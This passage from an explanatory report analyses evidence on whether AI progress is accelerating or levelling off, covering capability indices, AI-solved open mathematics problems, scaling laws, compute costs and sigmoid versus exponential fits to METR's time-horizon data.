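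The index is more useful for spotting a change in the pace of progress, but its scores still depend on the quality of the underlying benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular tests. It runs its own evaluations to limit the effect of developers choosing which results to publish.

### Whether progress has sped up

GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The next model to beat it in Epoch AI's record of the frontier, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. In early 2024, the index would have shown no progress since GPT-4, although the uncertainty was large (GPT-4's 90% interval was 121 to 130).

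Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The individual scores show no slowing over that time. The best score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months up to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. Fable 5 still held the record three months later, in September 2026, but an earlier record had stood slightly longer than that in early 2025.

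Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether the pace of progress changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML's second version. It fits eight candidate curves to each measure. These include a straight line, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning, a line that could break at a date the software chose, and several curves that bend upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

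The researchers judged the curves by how well they forecast new results rather than how closely they matched old ones. They fitted each curve to the early results, used it to predict later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical size of the errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

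Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across these three, the two separate straight lines predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a trend two to three times as steep. The study divides the models by type, and the types overlapped in time because companies kept releasing models without reasoning after September 2024, so it doesn't give a date for the break. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish exactly how fast progress now is.

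WeirdML scores showed no acceleration and were best fitted by a single straight line. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The record also contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change in the trend. The exception still matters because the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have made a special effort. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

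None of the eight candidate formulas was a sigmoid, and five were designed to speed up, so the study is a weak test of whether progress is about to level off. It is better evidence that progress had not already slowed, because the formula with two separate lines allowed for a slower second line, but the fitted one was steeper. A jump followed by a faster trend would also be expected if a new technique started its own curve before the old one had flattened. In that case, we can infer little from the steeper line about where the new curve will end.

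### Open problems in mathematics

Most benchmarks consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows. Open problems in mathematics don't have this limit, and AI systems have recently begun to solve them in large numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved by mathematicians and AI systems. They resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. In the best-known case, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee using internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

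This is unusually fast compared with an older estimate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, with data updated in 2020, found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of 117 years, so half were still open 117 years after they were proposed. At that rate, about 0.3 of 100 problems would be solved in six months. If 32 in 100 are solved in six months, the half-life is about eleven months. The comparison is rough because the lists differ and AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its figure, but no plausible bias would account for a difference of more than a hundredfold.

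Using a different list changes the exact number more than the overall picture. Ranking problems by mentions favours old, famous problems and those that other papers rely on as assumptions, which are not necessarily the hardest or the most important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using language models' pairwise comparisons. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 still covered 90 of those 500 problems.

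The same release shows how related problems can inflate a count of successes. In one 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The proof also ruled out Siegel zeros, which would have been a major result on its own. A list with separate entries for the two questions would count this one advance twice.

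A tally of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of all those it attempted. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so the successes needed fairly little compute. But a 6% success rate on about 4,000 problems leaves far more room for improvement than 32 solved problems out of 100 would suggest.

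Smaller counts can mislead because they can rise when someone merely updates the records. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these changes only meant that somebody had found or checked a solution from years earlier. Such updates can hardly explain results on the most-discussed problems, because people would have noticed an old solution sooner.

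djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at refuting conjectures, even though a computer can search through a huge number of cases for a counterexample. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%.

Mathematics is a mature field, and before 2026 fewer than one in a hundred of its famous unsolved problems were solved each year. The events of 2026 showed that many of these problems were solvable, but the ability to solve them had been scarce. This makes it hard to maintain that progress was slow because the accessible discoveries had already been made, as the sigmoid premise could suggest. A long stretch of small gains can therefore reflect the limits of a field's tools, and a new tool from outside can end it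 abruptly. Other mature fields may not have such a backlog of solvable problems, and most sciences would also need experiments, which take time and money however good the reasoning is.

The burst is weaker evidence that AI itself suddenly accelerated. Suppose that 100 problems all have a difficulty of 185 on the ECI scale and the same slope as ARC-AGI, and that the best model improves by a steady 14 points a year, from 150 in the first year to 206 in the fifth. Epoch AI's formula then gives these totals:

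| Year | Capability of the best model | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 | 164 | 1 |
| 3 | 178 | 19 |
| 4 | 192 | 81 |
| 5 | 206 | 99 |

In the fourth year, the model's steady improvement takes it past the level at which most of the problems become solvable, so it solves 62 of them. Real open problems vary much more in difficulty, which would spread the solutions over a longer period. But the example shows how steady improvement can produce few or no results for a long time, then many in a short time, and then almost none.

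The list of 100 problems in that table has a maximum too. If people and AI systems kept resolving 32 of them every six months, the remaining 68 would last about thirteen months. The rate will probably fall before then, because the easier problems tend to be resolved first. Bloom had hoped for something like this with the Erdős list, where resolving the more obscure problems would leave a core of hard and interesting ones.

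New problems could be added to the list, but the mathematician Terence Tao doubts that good ones will appear as fast as old ones are solved. Tao (2026) wrote in September that people are now mining the supply of fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of some distant digit of pi, but most of the answers would teach mathematicians nothing. If he is right, the number of important problems solved each year could fall within a few years even while AI systems continue to improve.

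## What scaling experiments show about diminishing returns

Test scores measure how good AI systems have become. To measure how much compute and data each improvement takes, researchers run scaling experiments, in which they train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of both. Returns diminished steeply at every scale in these experiments, including the scales at which the field was advancing fastest.

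### How a scaling experiment works

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well language models predict text. They collected about 20 million web documents, containing 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and set some of the text aside for testing. They then trained models ranging from 768 parameters (adjustable weights) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

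They measured error by the loss. At each position in the test text, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token.

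When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means a power law, which is the usual form of a scaling law:

L = A·C^(-a) + E

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because nobody can predict every next word. The difference L - E is the reducible error. The constant A sets the size of this error at one unit of compute, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

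Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, assuming the best model size for each budget. They left out the floor because their results showed no sign of flattening, but noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

The floor is hard to estimate for much the same reason as the ceiling of a sigmoid, because curves with different limits can fit the same data almost equally well. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a loss of 1 falls to 0.63 after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and to 0.40 after a hundred-millionfold increase. A curve with a floor of 0.1 and an exponent of 0.06 starts and ends at the same values and differs by only 2% in the middle. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that the slope can change from one range of scale to another, so a scaling law describes the range it was fitted to and may fail outside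 it.

The law also assumes that developers increase model size and data together. If they hold one fixed, increasing the other soon stops helping. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. They also found that it made little difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

### How steady progress coexists with falling returns

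With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(-0.05) is about 0.89. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. But if compute grows fourfold every year, the reducible error shrinks by about 7% a year and halves in ten years.

The table starts with a reducible error of 100 and compares two cases. In one, compute quadruples every year. In the other, budgets stop growing after year 4, and compute then grows 35% a year from chip improvements alone.

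| Year | Compute with steady growth | Reducible error | Compute with a frozen budget | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 87.1 | 16 | 87.1 |
| 4 | 256 | 75.8 | 256 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 66.0 | 467 | 73.5 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 57.4 | 850 | 71.4 |

In the first two years, 15 extra units of compute remove about 13 points of error. In the last two years of steady growth, 61,440 extra units remove about 8.5 points, so each unit removes roughly a six-thousandth as much error as before. The error still falls by 7% a year during this growth, but the yearly cut drops to 1.5% as soon as the budget freezes. Someone who saw only the error figures might conclude that the technique had reached its limit in year 4, although the same formula applies before and after the freeze.

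If compute grows exponentially, a power law implies that reducible error shrinks by a constant percentage each year, without the slow start or inflection point of a sigmoid. Returns per unit of compute were already diminishing for the smallest models Kaplan and his colleagues trained, years before ChatGPT. Diminishing returns are therefore weak evidence of which phase the field is in.

The loss is also hard to translate into what a model can do. If it falls by a seemingly negligible 0.01, the model gives a typical document of 1,000 tokens a probability about 22,000 times as high as before, because the small gains multiply across the tokens. This doesn't make the model 22,000 times as useful, but it shows why a small change in average error can go with a noticeable change in longer pieces of work.

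### A forecast of unaffordable progress

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued that computing requirements would soon hold the field back. They searched 1,058 papers on image recognition, question answering, translation and two other tasks for compute figures and compared these with the reported error rates, without training any models themselves.

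In statistical theory, making a model k times as accurate takes at least k² times as much data. The number of parameters in a deep network has to grow along with the data, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so compute must grow by a factor of at least k⁴. In the ImageNet results, compute grew with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took 2⁹, or about 500, times the compute.

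The ninth power is a rough estimate. The exponent's 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take between 128 and about 15,000 times as much compute. Compute also explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, so differences in method could account for much of the rest. The exponent was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection.

The projections attracted more attention than the exponents. The best ImageNet error rate at the time was 11.5%, counting only a system's first guess rather than the five allowed in the contest. Thompson and colleagues estimated that training such a system cost about $1 million. They projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost $100 billion. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) added in a magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, that the training would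 emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

The $100 billion figure depends heavily on which fit one uses. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, which with an exponent of nine would take about 1,800 times as much compute and cost roughly $2 billion. The hundred-thousandfold increase instead matches an exponent of about 14, which Thompson and colleagues got when they estimated compute from the hardware and training time. They also tried a formula in which compute grows exponentially with performance, which fitted the past data about equally well and gave a cost of $10 quintillion.

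Image recognition later improved with less compute than either exponent implied. By 2022 a Google model called CoCa had cut the error rate to 9.0% after about five days of training on 2,048 chips. A leading system of 2019, Noisy Student, had trained for six days on about 1,000 chips of an older type that was roughly half as fast. CoCa thus used about four times the compute, whereas the two exponents implied it would need nine or thirty times as much. This is only one comparison, and CoCa learned from a different and larger set of images. Its error rate was also still far from 5%, so the result doesn't show that reaching that target would have taken little compute.

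Thompson and his colleagues expected researchers to find more efficient methods or give up on such targets, rather than pay $100 billion for a better image recogniser. They hoped that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth left room for better algorithms. Their general warning was less accurate, because they underestimated how much companies were willing to spend on deep learning as a whole. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* cited the cost of training GPT-3, more than $4 million, as an example of the growing burden. Google's capital spending in 2025 exceeded $150 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although that paid for much more than training a single model.

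Improving language models requires an even steeper increase in compute than the one Thompson's group called "devastatingly high". An exponent of 0.05 means that compute grows with the twentieth power of the improvement in loss, compared with the ninth power for image errors. The two kinds of error are not directly comparable, but companies clearly found small reductions in a language model's loss worth paying for.

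### What extra points cost in dollars

*Scaling AI*, a report from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, estimates how often AI-generated programs would pass their tests if developers increased only the computing budget. The last column, calculated from the report's figures, shows the average cost of each additional percentage point.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Extra cost per point |
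|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | – |
| $100 million | 75% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | 90% | about $100 billion |

The gain in points per dollar falls sharply as spending grows, but the share of remaining failures that each tenfold increase removes is much more stable. The first tenfold increase removes 29%, the second removes 20%, and each of the three from $1 billion to $1 trillion removes about 21%. The later steps roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 0.1.

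CSET notes that record pass rates already exceeded the table's projections, because people had found better ways to use existing models. A government or company that looked only at the table would have expected a 90% pass rate to cost a trillion dollars. CSET also suggests that a small improvement can justify a high price if it makes a valuable task possible.

### Algorithmic progress

The formula with fixed values of A and a describes one training method. When researchers find a better method, reaching the same loss takes less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and they often express it as the extra compute the old method would have needed to achieve the same improvement.

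Developers changed how they divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that this left models with too little training text, and recommended increasing model size and data at the same rate. To demonstrate this, they trained a model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3.

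*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much compute this discovery saved without any new hardware. For each compute budget, it calculates the lowest loss a developer could reach by following Kaplan's formula, then how much compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan's formula required 1.75 times as much compute as Chinchilla's for models the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for models the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

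Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress are rougher. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or a little over twofold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, puts the growth of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at about tenfold a year. The post cites an estimate that physical compute grew three- to fourfold a year, which leaves about threefold a year for algorithms.

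With an exponent of 0.05, tenfold annual growth in effective compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% a year instead of 7%. If physical compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the error would still fall by about 5% a year.

Algorithmic progress partly depends on growing compute. The Chinchilla discovery was worth more than twice as much to developers of large models as to developers of small ones. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale. Thompson and his colleagues raised the possibility that better algorithms might require more computing power. If so, freezing compute budgets would slow algorithmic progress as well as the gains from scaling.

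### The disappointments of late 2024

In November 2024, several news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains. The Information reported that some OpenAI employees who had used Orion, the company's planned successor to GPT-4, said it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better than GPT-4 at programming. According to employees and other researchers, companies were running short of good text. OpenAI had partly filled the gap with text generated by earlier models, which made the new model resemble the old ones.

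A few days later Reuters reported similar delays and disappointments at other large AI companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the winning ImageNet system of 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". His opinion carried weight because few people had argued harder for scaling. He also stood to gain if ideas mattered more than budgets, because his new company had far less money than its competitors.

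The reports are good evidence that the models fell short of what their developers had hoped for, but weaker evidence that the scaling law had failed. A tenfold increase in compute should remove only about 11% of the reducible error, so a modest improvement is roughly what the law predicts. To show that the law had failed, someone would have to publish the loss of a large new model and compare it with the predicted value, which neither report did. However, a shortage of good text would be a reason for results to be worse than the law predicts, because the law assumes that data grows along with the model.

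OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Chollet took its results as proof that pretraining alone would not produce flexible intelligence. The Decoder reports that he pointed out it scored only about 10% on his ARC-AGI puzzles despite a huge increase in size, while people consistently scored above 95%. Scaling failed on this one kind of task, but the puzzles were designed so that the kind of knowledge pretraining supplies would be of little help. On Epoch AI's broader index, models without reasoning kept improving, though slowly.

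### Reasoning as a second input

By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had shown another way to use compute with o1, the first prominent reasoning model, released in September 2024. Developers train such a model by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to a pretrained one. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well. The model learns to work for longer, try several approaches and correct its own mistakes.

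This gave developers two new uses for compute: more reinforcement learning during training, and more thinking each time someone asks a question. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that 20 seconds of thinking per hand had improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, and the ratio may be quite different for other tasks, but a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 reached human level on Chollet's puzzles soon after ordinary language models had failed at them.

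Returns to thinking time also diminish. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy rising roughly in a straight line while compute grew exponentially. Suppose each tenfold increase in thinking time adds ten points to a score. A model that starts with one minute of thinking would need ten minutes to gain ten points, 100 minutes to gain 20, and almost 17 hours to gain 30.

A developer pays for training once, but pays for thinking with every answer. If a training run costs $100 million and the model answers a billion questions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each answer. Raising the cost of thinking from one cent to ten cents per answer would add $90 million in total. OpenAI initially charged about six times as much per token for o1 as for its standard model, GPT-4o. Longer thinking makes most sense where a right answer is worth a lot, as in research or programming.

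Chollet's view that scaling alone has reached its limit is compatible with rapid progress in deep learning, because reasoning models are still deep neural networks. His view would be evidence of a plateau only if deep learning consisted entirely of pretraining.

### Whether the gain from reasoning is temporary

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster progress since 2024 will probably not last. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it quickly without increasing their total budgets much. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can't grow faster than the budget. The post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027 and that progress would then return to roughly its earlier pace.

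A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds relatively little to total compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of that total. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold roughly doubles the total, from 100 to 199 units. A second hundredfold increase raises it to 10,099 units, about 51 times as much.

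The arithmetic does not show how much better developers will get at using the compute. They may find more efficient methods of reinforcement learning, as they did with pretraining, or discover another input that is still cheap to scale. Better pretraining may also make reasoning more productive, as some forecasters assume in their models. The post cites the gains from reinforcement learning, which arrived without faster growth in spending, as a sign that AI depends less on compute than many people believed.

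Epoch AI's index had not shown the predicted slowdown by June 2026. That was still early in the period in which the post expected progress to slow, so the forecast could turn out to be right.

### Limits of data, money and power

The most prominent recent warning about scaling comes from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises the panel's November 2026 report. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects later advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

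*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, one of which is that the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace continues. The panel thinks one method is becoming harder to extend, but it does not forecast a slowdown in AI as a whole. It leaves open whether that method's replacements will keep up the pace.

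How soon data runs out depends partly on how developers use it. If compute grows fourfold each year, the amount of text a model needs grows by about 45% a year under Kaplan's rule and doubles every year under the more efficient Chinchilla rule. A developer who has already used a tenth of all suitable text would exhaust the supply in a little over six years under Kaplan's rule and in about three years and four months under Chinchilla's.

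Stanford's AI Index argues that a shortage of data is not imminent, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a second-hand summary. Developers can get more out of existing text by removing duplicates and selecting the best documents. AI-generated text can't yet replace human writing in pretraining, but mixing the two can make training five to ten times as fast. The benefits are clearest for small models and specialised tasks such as programming, so they may not solve the problem for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also helps because it needs problems with checkable answers more than new prose.

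Money is a firmer limit, though companies show little sign of having reached it. CSET saw early signs that growth in the compute used for the largest models was slowing. But Stanford HAI reports that leading AI companies' spending on compute has since risen significantly and the largest cloud companies have been investing faster.

Whether companies can keep increasing their spending depends on what they earn. The AI100 panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't appear in economic statistics or in companies' returns. Consumers do seem to value it. The AI Index estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before. But most of these tools are free or nearly free, so their developers collect little of that value. For now, further growth in spending relies heavily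 on investors who expect much larger revenues later.

Better chips will not remove the need for that money. Between the ImageNet winner of 2012 and a leading system of 2018, compute grew more than a thousandfold, but Thompson and colleagues found that better hardware accounted for only a sixfold gain. That is about 35% a year, the rate in the frozen-budget example. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips improve by 35%, the cost of the largest training run roughly triples every year. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion today would rise to about $80 billion in four years and over $200 billion in five, more than Google's total capital spending in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* similarly expects that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

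Electricity shortages and local opposition could slow data centre construction sooner. The AI100 panel warns that data centres are straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Constantin says that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

If budgets froze, progress would slow but not stop. If chips kept improving by 35% a year and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, compared with about tenfold now. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, reducible error would then fall by 7% a year instead of 11%. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, it would fall by only 1.5% a year.

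## Curves fitted to the length of task AI can complete

Scaling laws relate a model's error to its inputs, but the error doesn't measure how much work the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. The time horizon has no built-in maximum. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had been growing exponentially for six years. In early 2026 other researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures and put the inflection point in the past.

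### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 170 tasks from programming, machine learning and related work. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. A task that takes a person nine minutes is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. One that takes eight hours is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times as fast. Software scores all the answers.

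The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

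Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this formula to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, m is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. If m equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

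This is also a logistic curve, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. It describes how one model performs on tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence that progress over the years follows a sigmoid.

METR bases the horizon on how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for two-hour tasks, because the horizons at which models succeeded 80% of the time were four to six times shorter.

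### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, it grows about 3.4-fold per year. The two end points alone imply a similar doubling time of 193 days, since the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings.

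The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If AI finds the test tasks unusually easy for their length, every model's measured horizon is too long, which raises the line without making it steeper. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would push back the predicted date of any milestone by only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years.

An experiment with METR's own programming work shows how large such an error could be. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same issues. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a competent newcomer, which someone who knows the code might finish in 24 minutes or less.

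The researchers checked whether the trend held only on tidy tasks. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a separate plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the length of task models could complete doubled about every 70 days. That figure is probably too short, because the benchmark's creators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take contractors.

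There were already hints of faster growth. o3 lay above the long-run line, and the frontier models released from 2024 onwards suggested a shorter doubling time, though there were only seven of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier error margins. *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the faster recent trend in the new version as growth of about tenfold a year.

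### Why early results cannot reveal a ceiling

A short derivation shows how long a sigmoid's ceiling stays hidden. Suppose that the time horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the height of the exponential that matches the curve's early part. (In the previous section, E stood for the floor of a scaling law.) The logistic formula from the first section then becomes:

h = E × K / (E + K)

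In each row of the table, the exponential has doubled once more.

| Exponential (hours) | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 28.6 | 38.5 |
| 80 | 44.4 | 74.1 |
| 160 | 61.5 | 138 |
| 320 | 76.2 | 242 |

At a horizon of five hours, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the horizon by about 13 minutes. Even at the inflection point, where the sigmoid reaches half its ceiling and the exponential reaches the full ceiling, the two curves differ by only a factor of two. That gap is one doubling, or a delay of seven months on METR's long-run trend.

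The gap then widens quickly, to threefold after one more doubling of the exponential, fivefold after two and ninefold after three. With a doubling time of 207 days, it would reach fivefold about 14 months after the inflection point. Someone who waits for a clear plateau will therefore get an answer fairly soon after growth starts to slow, but can't expect much warning.

Constance Crozier demonstrated the problem in a 2020 blog post, *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. Crozier simulated noisy measurements from a sigmoid with a known ceiling and refitted the curve as she added more data. Early fits missed the ceiling by a wide margin, and the fits became reliable only once the data had visibly begun to bend.

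The uncertainty in METR's measurements is larger than the differences in the table. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If the exponential curve was at 12 hours when the model came out, the true horizon would be 6 hours with a ceiling of 12 hours, and 12 hours with no ceiling. Both values lie inside the interval, so the estimate can't show whether growth is about to stop or will continue indefinitely.

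The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks in the suite. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, and the longest tasks took about 30 hours. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of any task the model attempted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. The time horizon has no maximum in theory, but a given set of tasks can measure it only up to a limit set by their length.

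Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of this error, because an unusually easy task raises all their scores. But this helps less with frontier models, whose results depend on a few long tasks that older models nearly always fail.

### What could produce a ceiling

The formula may also have a physical meaning. If one mistake at any step ruins a task, as in the earlier example of a 30-step job, a model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles that number, so a model's horizon quadruples when its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.75%.

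Suppose that 0.1% of steps go wrong for reasons that no further training can remove. The horizon can then never exceed about 690 steps. If the rest of the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon follows almost exactly the logistic curve above. To predict the plateau, a forecaster would need to know the unavoidable error rate while the avoidable errors were still far larger.

Real models can also notice a mistake and correct it, which raises the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined. o1, released about a year later, did this in only two of 32. If a model corrects nine out of ten of the errors it can't avoid making, the ceiling in this example rises tenfold, to about 6,900 steps.

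The length of task AI can complete may have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that could handle tasks of any length as well as a skilled person would have an infinite time horizon. They expected the trend to speed up because of training for longer independent work and, eventually, AI's contribution to AI research, though limits on compute could slow it.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

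In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which argues for a plateau and later became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They say METR had considered a sigmoid but dismissed a plateau in the near future because it estimated that the inflection point was far off. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's newer data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

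They used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential, so the exponential's typical error was about 3.5 times as large.

Most of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. They squared the difference between the predicted and actual horizons in raw units of time, whereas METR had compared logarithms. A 20% error is 22 minutes for o3 but 48 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes. After squaring, the o3 error counts about 750 times as much as the GPT-4 error and about 11 million times as much as a 20% error for GPT-2. On METR's scale, all three errors would count the same.

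The result therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Only five of the 15 came out in 2025, and only three after the supposed inflection point. A sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, so it can fit five points closely whether or not growth is about to end.

Fitting a curve by minimizing raw errors in minutes gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which are also the least certain because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Giving recent models more weight still has some merit, since a forecaster cares more about the current pace than about the pace in 2019.

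The sigmoid also had two advantages. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the same error they then used to compare the curves, while METR had chosen its line to minimise a different one. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential and is practically an exponential when its ceiling is very high, so if both are fitted to minimise the same error, the sigmoid can always fit the data at least as well. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

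### The model with two technologies

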